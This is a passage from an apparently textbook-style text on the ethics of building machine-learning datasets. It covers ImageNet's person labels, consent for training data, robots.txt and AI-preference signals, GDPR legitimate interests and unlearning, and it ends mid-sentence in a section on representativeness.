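Data minimisation can have little effect on a dataset's usefulness. Only three of the 1,000 categories in the ImageNet pictures used for its yearly competition describe people, but ImageNet's makers found 562,626 faces in 17% of the pictures. Luccioni and Crawford (2024) report in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet* that blurring those faces reduced accuracy only marginally.

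### Reusing whatever is at hand

Reusing a dataset looks like data minimisation, since nobody has to collect anything new, but the data may not suit the new task. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) measured how often, between 2015 and 2020, researchers used datasets that came from other tasks. They calculated this for each of 133 tasks, such as face recognition, using a public catalogue that links papers to datasets and tasks.

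| Group of tasks | Share of dataset use borrowed from other tasks (median task) |
|---|---|
| All tasks | 57.8% |
| Computer vision | 71.9% |
| General methods | 74.1% |
| Language processing | 27.4% |

Only 7.49% of papers on image generation tested their models on datasets made for that task. Researchers made datasets for their own tasks but used them less than the famous ones. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all dataset use.

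Koch and colleagues stress that borrowing is not wrong in itself, and that sharing datasets has helped the field advance. Their figures do not show whether the reuse was permitted. Hardly anyone would mind an image generator trained on borrowed pictures of cars. Reuse is common in research on student data. *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026), a survey of that field, found that 116 of 172 datasets came from an earlier publication, though it did not measure how many served a new task.

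Anyone who reuses a dataset for a new purpose should check that the licence allows it, as *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* (2024) advises, but a licence gives only the permission of the dataset's owner, who may never have asked the people in it. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) recounts the history of the Pima Indians Diabetes Dataset, as traced by the historian Joanna Radin. Members of the Pima community took part in medical research, and machine-learning researchers then used their records thousands of times as a "toy" problem for trying out classifiers. Taking part in research had not significantly reduced the community's rates of obesity or diabetes.

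### Collecting as archivists do

Archivists have long had to decide what to keep. Jo and Gebru (2019), in *Lessons from Archives*, recommend their methods to machine-learning researchers. They place ways of collecting on a scale from "laissez-faire", which means taking whatever is available in bulk, to "interventionist", in which people choose each source for a stated reason. They interviewed archivists at the Hoover Archives in Stanford, who work in four steps:

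1. A committee writes a mission statement that names the topics or groups the archive exists to document.
2. It turns this into a collection policy, which sets out what the archive will and won't take and where staff should look.
3. Curators appraise each possible acquisition. They ask whether it fits the mission, how rare it is, whether its origin is authentic and what value it will have for future generations.
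4. Staff go through the material by folder or document, and discard items that are irrelevant or too private.

They also record their decisions, so that a later reader can find out why something is missing.

Jo and Gebru contrast this with WebText, the 8 million documents on which OpenAI trained its language model GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI collected pages linked in Reddit posts that had at least three more upvotes than downvotes. A 2013 American survey had found that Reddit's users were disproportionately young, male and urban. An archivist would start by asking whose English the collection should contain. Jo and Gebru draft a mission statement for a companion dataset of the English spoken by Americans who rarely write online, and suggest collecting it through community archives, oral histories and recording kits sent to rural areas.

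They admit that this would take far more money and time, and that nobody has shown it can work at the scale of machine-learning datasets. It also gives curators a lot of power over what gets in. They reply that dividing the decisions among several people at several levels still spreads power more widely than leaving them to one engineer with a scraper. The method seems much better suited to a thousand hours of speech than to the training text of a large language model.

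### Refusal and the case against it

Cifor and colleagues built the Manifest-No around the right to refuse, and some data do seem better left uncollected. One reason is that the data make something possible that somebody will later misuse. Jo and Gebru reprint a page from *LIFE* magazine of December 1941, which taught readers to tell Japanese faces from Chinese ones after the attack on Pearl Harbor. A large dataset of faces labelled by such features would let a machine sort millions of people in the same way. Refusing to make a dataset is also more reliable than withdrawing it later. *Data and its (dis)contents* mentions a dataset that its hosts took down in June 2019 but people could still download in 2020.

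Other objections concern the task itself. Some researchers have tried to predict sexual orientation from photographs. Better data would not resolve the objection, because an inaccurate predictor would spread falsehoods about people and an accurate one would expose their sexual orientation.

The strongest argument against refusal is that leaving people out of data harms them too. A program that looks for skin cancer in photographs needs pictures of every skin type, and its makers need those pictures labelled by skin type to test it on each group. If they refuse to record skin type, the program may miss cancers in dark skin without anyone noticing. Jo and Gebru also point out that documenting discrimination sometimes requires categorising people as others perceive them.

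The argument that somebody else will collect the data anyway is weaker, because any collector could use it to justify any dataset. Somebody else often does collect the data, as when other users uploaded larger sets of Bluesky posts after van Strien had removed his. But the argument holds only if the careful collector's version would replace the careless one, and the Bluesky uploaders showed no sign of wanting a more careful version.

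Much of the disagreement is about whether anyone could check the label. A biopsy can confirm a melanoma, and the patient gains from an accurate diagnosis, but no comparable test could confirm that a stranger in a photograph is a "failure", which was one of ImageNet's categories.

### ImageNet's categories for people

The full ImageNet has 14.2 million pictures under 21,841 nouns. The competition used a small part of it. Its makers took the nouns from WordNet, a database of English words that Princeton began in the 1980s. They searched the web for pictures of each noun and paid online workers to confirm the matches. In 2009 they deleted nouns marked as offensive in WordNet, but 2,832 categories for people remained.

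Ten years after ImageNet's release, the AI scholar Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen looked through its categories for people. Their essay *Excavating AI* describes a child in sunglasses labelled "failure, loser" and a pregnant woman asleep on an aeroplane labelled "snob". Other categories included "Bad Person", "Kleptomaniac" and racial slurs. The photographs included selfies and holiday pictures whose owners didn't know they were in the dataset. Crawford and Paglen trained a classifier on these categories and put it online as ImageNet Roulette, where people could upload a picture of themselves and see how it labelled them.

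The ImageNet team reviewed the categories as well. For *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami et al., 2019), the team asked twelve graduate students to flag every category that was offensive or could offend if misapplied. Online workers then rated from 1 to 5 how easily each remaining word brought a picture to mind, and the team recommended against training on any category rated below 4.

| Categories for people | Number | Pictures |
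|---|---|---|
| Original | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |
| Flagged as offensive or sensitive | 1,593 | 600,040 |
| Too hard to picture | 1,081 | 443,547 |
| Left | 158 | 133,697 |

The team removed both groups in a new version released in 2021. Crawford and Paglen had welcomed the plan as a first step but doubted that "technical de-biasing" would solve the deeper problem (The Art Newspaper, 2019).

Better sampling could not have solved this problem either. Sampling helps when a group is under-represented, as women were in the data for Suresh and Guttag's smile detector. But a "failure" category with perfect proportions of every age, sex and skin colour would only teach a model to apply the insult equally across groups. Even an inoffensive label can describe something that isn't visible in the picture. A representative sample of philanthropists would look much like a sample of other people, so a model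 could identify them only by learning the settings and clothes that are common in search engine results.

An experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests that models do learn such things. Their classifier, trained on 143 of the inoffensive categories, was right 63.8% of the time on those that were easy to picture and 53.0% of the time on the others. Guessing would have been right less than 1% of the time. The classifier scored 89% on "ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times, because the search results were full of old artefacts.

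Luccioni and Crawford call the underlying mistake "automated essentialism", the belief that a person's identity is fixed and visible and that someone else can assign it from a picture. They found it in the 158 remaining categories too. "Friend" and "stranger" describe a relationship, which a picture of one person can't show, and every picture of a "rapper" showed a Black man. Yang and colleagues had warned that a "safe" label was only inoffensive, and that inferring it from a picture might still be impossible or unethical.

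Luccioni and Crawford conclude that datasets should not assign categories to human beings at all. Taken literally, this would rule out the skin-type labels that a cancer detector needs. But they praise a dataset whose participants agreed to take part, were paid and stated their own age and gender, so their objection seems to be mainly to labels that strangers impose. Yang and colleagues suggest labeling what someone is doing instead, such as "person interacting with a basketball", which requires assuming much less about the person than "basketball player" does.

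The clean-up came too late to have much effect. Luccioni and Crawford checked 65 models in a popular software library and found that only one used the 2021 version, although 20 were newer than that version.

### Who can stop the project

Jo and Gebru explain that many archivists belong to professional bodies that can expel members for breaking a code of ethics. If an employer wants them to lower their standards, this gives them a reason to refuse and some support if they do. An engineer who objects to a dataset can usually raise the objection only with a manager.

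Outsiders can at least ask who is in charge. Züger, State and Winter (2026), in *Impact Matters!*, designed an audit for AI projects that claim to serve the public, with advice from Greenpeace and another campaigning organisation. Auditors read a project's documents and hold at least four interviews, two with an organisational lead and two with a technical lead, drawing on 218 questions. They then rate the project on 32 criteria, using a five-step scale from green to red. Several questions concern whether the project should exist:

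- Did the team carefully consider ways of reaching the goal without an algorithm?
- How did affected people take part in the decision to use AI?
- Are the expected effects hard to reverse, and could someone else adapt the system for mass surveillance?
- Who in the project team has the final say?

The last question covers only the team, so a project can answer it fully even if nobody outside has any power to stop it. The audit also takes place once a system is in use, and only if its owners agree, which probably keeps the worst projects away. Züger and colleagues had completed two of a planned 15 audits when they wrote the paper, so it is too early to know whether the questions change anything. A team could ask itself the same questions before collecting any data, when a bad answer would be much easier to act on.

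### The invented city's answer

The invented city recorded its 10,000 hours of help-line calls to run the help line. It first states the purpose of the new dataset as "improving services with AI", which would allow almost any use. It then narrows this to transcribing calls in four languages so that staff can search them. It rules out identifying callers by voice, judging their mood and selling the data.

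Next, the city tests existing speech recognisers on calls that its own staff act out. If one worked well in languages A and B, the city would need recordings only in C and D, and at most 1,000 of the 10,000 hours. Suppose instead that none works well on telephone speech in any of the four languages. The city then needs its own data, but it can afford to transcribe only 1,000 hours, so its engineers have no reason to receive more.

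The likely harms are serious. People ring about debts, illness and violence at home, and a transcriber in a small language community may recognise a caller's voice. Abandoning the project would protect these callers, but if the city later bought a commercial speech recogniser, speakers of D might get the worst service.

The case for compatibility is weak for the old recordings. Both purposes concern the help line, but the calls are sensitive, and few callers would have expected their voices to be used to train software. In an opinion on AI models, EDPB (2024) stressed the importance of such reasonable expectations when regulators weigh a developer's interests against people's rights. The presumption in favour of research probably doesn't help, since the city wants a working tool, not new knowledge.

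The city therefore decides to make the dataset, but only from the calls of people who agree. It lets a panel that includes speakers of all four languages halt the work at any point before training starts. These precautions disadvantage speakers of D most, because they have the fewest calls.

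## Getting consent

The invented city will use only the calls of people who agree, so it must first decide what counts as agreement. Medical researchers faced that question long before anyone trained a model on people's words, and most of today's consent rules derive from theirs.

### Where the conditions came from

In 1947 American judges at Nuremberg, ruling on the case of doctors who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners, set out ten rules for research on people. The first requires voluntary consent, meaning that the person can choose freely and knows enough to decide, and the ninth lets the person end the experiment. Despite these rules, the US Public Health Service went on observing untreated syphilis in several hundred Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, without telling them what they had, until a journalist exposed the study in 1972. Congress then set up a commission, whose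 Belmont Report (1979) divided informed consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness.

Under the GDPR, consent to the use of personal data must be informed, freely given, specific and unambiguous, and people must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. Silence and pre-ticked boxes don't count as unambiguous consent. Consent to the use of health data and other sensitive categories must also be explicit.

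These conditions suit a trial in which a doctor asks a patient about one treatment with a known end date, but they fit much less well when someone reuses old data to train a model.

| Condition | What it asks for | How reuse for training breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Informed | The person understands who will use the data, for what, and at what risk | Someone who wrote a forum post in 2012 could not have foreseen language models, and the developer may not know the uses either |
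| Free | Refusing costs the person nothing important | A platform makes agreement a condition of keeping an account |
| Specific | The person agrees to each purpose separately | One general-purpose model can translate letters, write advertisements and sort job applicants |
| Revocable | The person can stop the use | Deleting a file doesn't change a model that has already learned from it |

Medical researchers met a milder version of the problem with stored blood and tissue, which outlast the study that collected them. Revised American rules for federally funded research let people give "broad consent" to future studies of a described kind. Hospitals and universities have ethics committees that can reject a bad study on the participants' behalf. A developer who used broad consent for training data without such a committee would be asking people to agree to a wide range of future uses with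 no one to review them.

### Asking each person

Opt-in comes closest to meeting all four conditions, but it is slow and expensive. Collectors of web data often cannot contact the people concerned, and many of those they could contact would never answer.

Creative work adds another difficulty, because several people may have to agree. Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026), in *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*, give the example of a music track with several singers, a songwriter, a producer, sound engineers and samples from another artist. They also object that opting in to training is a single yes or no, which gives people no direct control over how, where or for how long others use the model.

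Hutiri and colleagues propose checking consent again each time someone uses the model. A singer might allow imitations of her voice for teaching but forbid them in advertisements. When a user requests a song in her voice, a software agent would compare the request with her conditions, and the model would produce the song only if the request met them. This approach works well for style and likeness, which copyright mostly doesn't protect. But it works only while the developer controls the model, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without the agent. The researchers work at Sony AI, whose parent company owns a large music business and would gain from a system that can license each use.

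### Opt-out registers

A register collects objections in one place, and developers check their data against it before training. The start-up Spawning opened one for artists in 2022, along with a tool for searching the image dataset LAION-5B. Stability AI promised to respect the register when training the third version of its image generator.

Recognising every copy of a registered work is hard. If a register lists web addresses, an entry for one copy of a drawing does not cover the same drawing on a fan page. If a better register recognised each copy independently with a probability of 90%, its chance of recognising all ten copies of a work would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A register of people would have a worse problem, because it would have to store their names, faces or voices to find them, and so would itself become a sensitive dataset.

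Hutiri and colleagues add that nobody can object to every AI system, including those that don't exist yet, and that developers still control whether an objection has any effect. They consider opt-outs effective only if developers also disclose what they trained on. Some researchers have suggested that a representative body could manage objections for many artists. This would reduce the paperwork but would not help artists who have never heard of the register.

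### Licences

A licence is permission, on stated terms, from whoever holds the rights to a work. Creative Commons licences let authors allow reuse in advance, and can require credit or forbid commercial use. They don't provide consent from the people shown in a work. In 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a set of about a million face photographs. The photographers had shared them on Flickr under Creative Commons licences, but nobody had asked the people in the pictures for consent.

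Platforms can also license what their users write. In 2024 Reddit agreed to supply its users' posts to Google for AI training, under terms that users had accepted when they joined. Those terms give legal permission, but they hardly count as consent by the standard of the Manifest-No, which rejects one-click consent that lasts forever.

### How robots.txt works

A site owner can put a plain text file called robots.txt at the site's root address. A crawler (a program that follows links and copies pages) is supposed to read this file first. The file groups instructions by crawler name. For example, the line "User-agent: GPTBot" followed by "Disallow: /" asks OpenAI's training crawler to stay away from the whole site. A crawler that isn't named follows the group marked with an asterisk, and if there is no such group, it may fetch everything. The file can't force a crawler to comply. The convention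 dates from 1994, when site owners mainly wanted to keep crawlers from overloading their servers.

A robots.txt file specifies which crawlers may fetch a page, but it has no standard way to specify what they may do with it. If the same crawler collects pages for both search and training, a blogger can't use the file to allow one and forbid the other. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a successor that would also handle payment, cites an estimate that such mixed-use bots make more than a third of classified crawler requests. Blocking them can remove a small site from search results. The file also can't set a price for a page, and it doesn't cover copies of the text on other sites. People who post on a platform don't control its robots.txt, and people described on a page control neither the page nor the file.

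In the EU the file can have legal force. The 2019 copyright directive lets anyone mine works they can lawfully access, unless the rightholder has reserved this use "by machine-readable means". The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to identify and respect such reservations. A reservation protects the copyright holder and does not establish whether people named in the text consented to its use.

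### The successors to robots.txt

In 2025 Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, introduced Content Signals. As *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) explains, these add a line to robots.txt with separate preferences for search, AI training and AI input (using a page to answer a question). Another protocol, TDMRep, lets publishers attach terms to a single page or file.

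The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is trying to agree on a common vocabulary for stating preferences about how AI systems use content. Its working group aimed for a proposed standard by August 2026, according to IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*, but missed the date. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), the draft of 19 August, still carries a warning that its contents don't reflect consensus. It has two categories, AI training and search, and publishers can allow or disallow each one or leave it unstated. A publisher who wants to appear in search results but not in training data would write "train-ai=n, search=y". If two statements conflict, the more restrictive one applies, although a contract that permits the use would probably override both.

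The definitions matter more than the syntax. "Training" covers only models that generate synthetic content, so a publisher's decision to disallow it doesn't seem to apply to a face-recognition system. "Search" excludes summaries, and the group removed its disputed terms on AI output, so the draft has no label for using a page in a chatbot's answer. A robots.txt file shows only that the server supplied a preference, so a recipient can't assume that it comes from the author.

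Keller and Thomson state that the vocabulary doesn't ensure that anyone follows the preferences. Participants at a March 2026 meeting also repeated that they were not building technical enforcement, according to notes the IETF published. The standard would therefore make refusals easier to understand, but leave courts and regulators to decide what happens to those who ignore them.

### How many sites refuse

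Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) made the first large audit of these signals over time in *Consent in Crisis*. They examined three open collections of training text, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, all derived from the web archive Common Crawl. They took the 2,000 websites that supplied the most text to each collection, about 3,950 distinct sites in all, and added a random 10,000 from the ten million sites common to all three. They retrieved monthly copies of each site's robots.txt and terms of service for January 2016 to April 2024 from the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They measured text in tokens, the word fragments that language models read.

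| Text from sites that fully block at least one AI organisation's crawler | 2023 | April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all tokens in the three collections | About 1% | 5–7% |
| Share of tokens from the largest sites | Under 3% | 20–33% |
| Share of tokens from news sites among the largest | 3% | Nearly 45% |

Site owners began blocking AI crawlers more often after OpenAI and Google introduced separate crawler names for AI training in 2023, which let them block those crawlers by name. Terms of service were stricter than these blocks and restricted about 45% of the text in the C4 dataset, but most crawlers don't check them.

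A site counted as restricted if it blocked even one of the organisations in the study, including the non-profit Internet Archive. Much less data could be restricted for a single developer. Among the largest sites in C4, those that blocked OpenAI supplied 25.9% of the tokens, while those that blocked Meta supplied 4.1%. Many site owners may not have known the name of Meta's crawler, so the difference probably doesn't just reflect greater trust in Meta. Similarly, 4.5% of sites blocked two crawler names that Anthropic said it didn't use but didn't block its real crawler.

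Longpre and colleagues projected that another 2–4% of all tokens would become restricted by April 2025. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* summarises a later study of popular sites, which found that growth slowed after the initial surge.

In the newest count, *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) crawled every Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domain on lists drawn from Common Crawl in October 2026, and reached 3,445,751 sites. Of these, 45,837 (1.3%) opted out of AI training, with rates ranging from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Popular sites opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as unranked ones. These figures don't show a decline since 2024, because Longpre and colleagues weighted sites by how much text they supplied, while Lawenda counted every site equally.

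Lawenda also identified who wrote each signal by matching the files against the templates of hosting and shop platforms. In the Czech Republic, 78% of opt-outs came from platforms that opt out by default. Most were shops on Shoptet, whose default setting allows search and disallows training. The line appeared on 23 of 25 sampled shops within a few weeks in August and September 2026. Without that template, the Czech opt-out rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84%. Default opt-outs reached 60% to 95% of a platform's sites, but at most 2.1% of owners opted out where they had to turn the setting on themselves.

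Depending on the platform, the default settings may refuse or permit AI training on behalf of a shopkeeper who has never opened the settings page. Lawenda calls this "delegated consent". It is legally unsettled whether a platform's default counts as the rightholder's own reservation.

Counts of opt-outs based on Common Crawl's archive are also too low. Common Crawl respects robots.txt, so sites that block its crawler rarely appear on lists made from the archive. In Lawenda's random sample of 10,000 domains from the Slovak registry, 4.30% of the reachable ones opted out, compared with 2.94% of those on the Common Crawl list.

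### Whether crawlers obey

The crawlers that big developers openly identify as theirs seem to obey robots.txt more often than other crawlers do. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites one study in which major AI crawlers generally respected robots.txt and another that found moderate compliance, with some violations by bots that identified themselves as other bots.

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, ran a more controlled test on Duke University's websites. They changed the robots.txt rules over 40 days and watched 130 bots that identified themselves. Bots complied less as the rules became stricter, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file at all. The test covers one university, and it is least informative about scrapers that hide their identity, which they have the most reason to do when a site has refused them. *terms.txt*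 mentions an August 2025 report by Cloudflare that the AI search company Perplexity was using undeclared crawlers to fetch pages from sites that had blocked its declared one.

Even if every crawler obeyed a site's refusal, the refusal would only prevent future collection. Common Crawl has stored pages since 2008, so a developer can train on a 2019 copy of a site that began refusing crawlers in 2024.

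### Using personal data without consent

The GDPR doesn't always require consent, which is one of its six legal grounds for using personal data. AI developers often rely on another, "legitimate interests". To use this ground, an organisation must have a lawful and real interest, need the data to pursue it, and weigh that interest against the interests and rights of the people concerned. Those people can object afterwards, as under an opt-out rule.

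In December 2024, in an opinion requested by Ireland's regulator, the European Data Protection Board accepted that legitimate interest can be a legal basis for training AI on personal data, but said each case must be assessed individually. The assessment considers what people would reasonably expect, which depends partly on whether they made the data public, what relationship they have with the developer and whether they know the data are online. Developers can strengthen their case by leaving time between announcing the training and starting it, and by letting people object without giving reasons. If a developer trains a model unlawfully, a regulator can order the developer to erase the dataset or even the model.

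Meta relied on legitimate interests as its legal basis when it began training on European adults' public posts in May 2025. It notified users and offered a form for objecting, and a court in Cologne refused a consumer group's request to stop the training. The data included posts from users who missed the notice as well as from those who had no objection.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to name legitimate interest as a legal ground for using personal data in AI. The proposal, part of a package of changes to digital laws called the Digital Omnibus, kept the balancing test and added an unconditional right to object, according to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*. In February 2026 the EU's data protection bodies called the clause unnecessary, as IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reports, and in April the member states also opposed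 it, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. By the time industry groups protested, the member states had moved the point into a recital, an explanatory passage without binding force. IVSZ's *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) argues that this would not give businesses the certainty they need.

On 21 October the member states put the clause back, as Article 88bis. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, reads it as confirming current practice. Developers could use personal data to build and run AI without consent, but they would still have to weigh people's interests and let them object. Sensitive data could be present only incidentally, and a developer that found any would have to delete them or, if that was impossible, keep them out of the model's output.

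The campaign group noyb, in *AI* (2026), reads the same article as a general permission that presumes the company's interest prevails, and points out that the safeguards mostly repeat existing duties. "Automatically lawful" seems too strong, because the clause refers to the existing ground, which includes the balancing test. But noyb's criticism about objections is fair. The Commission had proposed an unconditional right to object, whereas the member states refer to the GDPR's ordinary right, under which people usually have to give reasons relating to their own situation.

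None of this is law. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the member states' position (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*), and the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. Its political groups were still far apart in October (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*). Negotiations between the institutions can start only after Parliament has settled its position.

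### Why withdrawal is hard after training

Deleting a recording from a dataset takes seconds, but removing its effect on a trained model is much harder. A model's parameters are numbers that start out arbitrary, and training changes nearly all of them slightly after each batch of examples. Each change depends on the earlier ones. No parameter ends up reflecting only one recording, and removing one caller's contribution would require knowing how every later step would have gone without it.

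The only sure method is to train again without the recording, which may be affordable for the city's small recogniser and costs a fortune for a large language model. Engineers can reduce the cost by dividing the data into shards, training a separate model on each and combining their answers. One withdrawal then means retraining one shard. The saving shrinks quickly as more people withdraw, because the expected share of shards affected is

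1 − (1 − 1/*S*)*ᵏ*

for *S* shards and *k* withdrawals spread at random. With 20 shards, one withdrawal affects 5% of the work and 50 withdrawals affect about 92%. The small models also see less data each, which usually makes them less accurate.

Developers have tried methods that take less computation than retraining a model from scratch, using extra training to suppress what it learned from certain examples. Proving that the information has gone is difficult, since a model may not produce a passage in response to one prompt but produce it in response to another. Hutiri and colleagues point out that developers also train newer models on text or images generated by older ones, which makes the people behind the original data untraceable.

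Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier use of the data unlawful. A truthful promise about withdrawal therefore gives a date until which the organisation can remove someone's data completely. After that date, it can only leave them out of the next version of the dataset.

### Two objections to individual consent

In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021), Salomé Viljoen argues that data collected from one person also affects others, whereas the discussion so far has assumed that it affects the person who consents. According to Viljoen, the law focuses on the "vertical" relation between a person and the company that collects their data, and neglects the "horizontal" relations between that person and others who share some feature with them. In one of Viljoen's examples, a man uploads a picture of his tattoo, and police software trained on such pictures later links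 a different man with a similar tattoo to a gang. The second man never had a chance to consent. Because companies collect data largely to learn about groups, Viljoen considers such effects normal and proposes that democratic institutions decide which uses of data to allow.

In the city's project, a caller who refuses consent keeps her recording out of the training set, but the finished recogniser will still transcribe her next call because it learned from other people's speech. That may not trouble her much, but software trained to detect distress would be more serious, since recordings from callers who agreed would make it possible to judge the moods of those who refused. Her refusal would not prevent this, but the city's decision to rule out judging moods protects all callers equally.

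Collective decisions can also wrong individuals. A majority of D speakers might vote to release every recording, including that of a woman who rang about her husband's violence. But each D speaker who refuses makes the recogniser a little worse for the rest. Viljoen accepts that some collection could be justified for the public good even where individuals object, which is hard to accept for recordings of this kind. A sensible combination would let a group set limits on use and let each person refuse any use within those limits, though how a group could give or withhold consent is a large, separate question.

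Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum make a related objection, which they call the "tyranny of the minority", in *Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent* (2014). If a few people volunteer information, an analyst can infer the same information about everyone else. They cite research on a social network in which researchers could infer other users' attributes once about a fifth of users had revealed theirs.

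In a hypothetical example, a shop asks 1,000 customers whether it may link their purchases to their health records, and 200 agree. Of these, 30 buy a certain supplement, and 24 of the 30 have kidney disease, compared with only 8 of the other 170. The shop can now estimate that any customer who buys the supplement has an 80% chance of kidney disease, including buyers among the 800 who refused. If one more buyer had refused, the sample would have included 29 buyers and the estimate would have changed by less than three percentage points, so no individual's decision makes a noticeable difference.

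One reply is that people who agree may differ from those who don't. Perhaps sick buyers were more willing to take part, and only 40% of the buyers who refused have the disease. The shop's guess would then be wrong about most of them. This limits what the shop knows, but a wrong guess can still lead an insurer to raise healthy customers' premiums.

Refusing to share data protects people against exposure, though it does little to stop a model from inferring facts about them from other people's data. Models sometimes reproduce parts of their training data word for word, but they can't reproduce a recording they weren't trained on. Barocas and Nissenbaum think consent should operate within rules about which uses are acceptable whatever anyone agreed to, much as a patient can't consent to just any experiment. For example, a law against using inferred health data to set premiums would help all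 customers, including those who refused to share their data.

### The invented city asks its callers

The city's first draft of a notice is a recorded message at the start of each call:

> Calls may be recorded for training and quality purposes. By staying on the line you agree to this.

A phone message telling callers that their calls may be used for "training" would not get valid consent to train a machine learning model on them. Most callers would think "training" meant staff training. Someone calling about an eviction can't realistically hang up, so their agreement isn't free, and staying on the line doesn't clearly show agreement. The message also bundles two purposes together and offers no way to withdraw.

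The second draft goes out after the call, when the caller has already received help. The city sends it as a text or a short voice message in the caller's own language:

> We would like to use the recording of your call on 3 March to teach software to turn speech into text, so that our staff can search calls. A transcriber will listen to it. We will not use it to identify you by voice or judge your mood, and we will not sell it. If you say no, we will help you just as we do now. You can change your mind by replying to this message. Until 1 June we can remove your recording completely. After that we will delete it and leave it out of the next version of the software, but the current version will already have learned from it. May we use it? If you do not answer, we will not use it.

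The notice also gives the city's name and a number to call with questions. Consent given to public authorities is suspect under the GDPR because people may be afraid to refuse, so the city must be able to show that refusing has no negative consequences. It can't use legitimate interests as its legal basis instead, because public authorities may not rely on them when they carry out their official tasks.

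A caller's consent doesn't cover the other people heard or mentioned on the recording. The staff member who answered may find it hard to refuse an employer. Callers also talk about neighbours, children and violent partners, none of whom agreed, so the city has transcribers remove names and identifying details.

Suppose the replies come in as follows, with each rate applying to hours of recordings.

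| Language | Recorded hours | Agreement | Usable hours | Share of recorded hours | Share of usable hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7,000 | 60% | 4,200 | 70% | 76.6% |
| B | 2,000 | 50% | 1,000 | 20% | 18.2% |
| C | 800 | 30% | 240 | 8% | 4.4% |
| D | 200 | 20% | 40 | 2% | 0.7% |
| Total | 10,000 | 54.8% | 5,480 | 100% | 100% |

The city has 5,480 hours of calls and can transcribe only 1,000, but it has just 40 hours in D, however it spends its budget. At six minutes a call, that is 400 calls, and a few frequent callers could account for many of them. The D speakers who agreed may also be younger, or more at ease with officials, than those who didn't.

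Under an opt-out rule, if only 10% of D speakers had objected, the city would have 180 usable hours instead of 40. Most of the extra 140 hours would have come from people who didn't read the message or couldn't understand it. Their silence wouldn't be consent, even if the smaller dataset greatly reduced accuracy.

The city can still find out why so many D speakers said no or didn't reply. The D speakers on its panel say callers are indeed afraid that a transcriber will know them. The city offers to use transcribers who live elsewhere and asks new callers for consent on those terms. It decides not to pay people for each recording they release, because callers in debt would find the money hardest to refuse.

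## Choosing whom the dataset represents

The invented city may use 5,480 hours of calls but can only pay to transcribe 1,000 of them, so someone has to choose which 1,000. The EU's AI Act requires "sufficiently representative" data for high-risk systems, but engineers told to make the sample representative could produce three very different datasets.

### Four meanings of "representative"

*Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) traces the word "representativeness" from nineteenth-century statistics to present-day research on fairness in AI. In every use, one thing stands for another, but people disagree about what qualifies the first to stand for the second. Four of the word's meanings would each give the city a different target.

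| Meaning | Target | What the invented city would do |
|---|---|---|
| A miniature of the population | Each group has the same share of the dataset as of the population | Transcribe 700 hours of A, 200 of B, 80 of C and 20 of D |
| Coverage of every group | Each group has enough examples for the model to work | Transcribe 250 hours of each language, or as many as it has |
| A typical case | The examples resemble the commonest kind | Transcribe 1,000 hours of ordinary calls in A |
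| Someone who speaks for others | A person knows a group's interests and can defend them | Ask speakers of each language to sit on its panel |

The Norwegian statistician Anders Kiaer promoted the miniature in 1895, when he told the International Statistical Institute that a well-planned sample could replace a full count. Some of his colleagues thought the idea was dangerous. A miniature can match its population only on the traits that somebody checks. Chasalow and Levy illustrate this with a Jorge Luis Borges story in which a group tries to assemble a congress of the whole world and can't decide whether a Uruguayan rancher also represents men with red beards. The city's sample could match the mix of its four languages exactly and still include too few elderly callers or too few bad phone lines.

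Random selection largely avoids this difficulty because it favours no trait, including those nobody thought to measure, though any single sample may be unbalanced by chance. In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman treated representativeness as a property of the sampling method, not of the sample. A designer may give small groups a much higher chance of selection, as long as the designer knows those chances and corrects for them afterwards. By Neyman's standard, a sample with far too many D speakers could still represent the whole city.

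The typical case is the riskiest of the four. American newspapers treated *Middletown*, Helen and Robert Lynd's 1929 study of Muncie, Indiana, as a portrait of the nation. But the Lynds had chosen Muncie partly because it had few Black or foreign-born residents, so their typical town was closer to an ideal than to an average. They also left Black pupils out of a table of schoolchildren's opinions on questions including whether the white race was the best on earth.

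A person can represent a group by speaking for it or by being typical of it, as the history of American crop statistics shows. From the 1860s the Department of Agriculture relied on volunteer farmers, chosen for their good judgement, who estimated their neighbours' harvests as well as their own. The estimates had errors, so in the 1920s officials began asking each farmer only about his own farm. The volunteers then needed to resemble other farmers, but they were unusually able. Random sampling eventually solved that problem, but it ended the long relationships between the department and its reporters.

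Whichever meaning of representativeness the city picks, it also has to decide which population the dataset should represent. Some residents may never have called the help line because nobody there speaks their language, and the dataset would leave them out however the city divided the recorded hours.

### Why size does not cure bias

The 5,480 hours are more than half of everything the help line recorded, which might seem enough to settle any question about its callers. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived a formula for how far the average in a dataset lies from the true average in the population:

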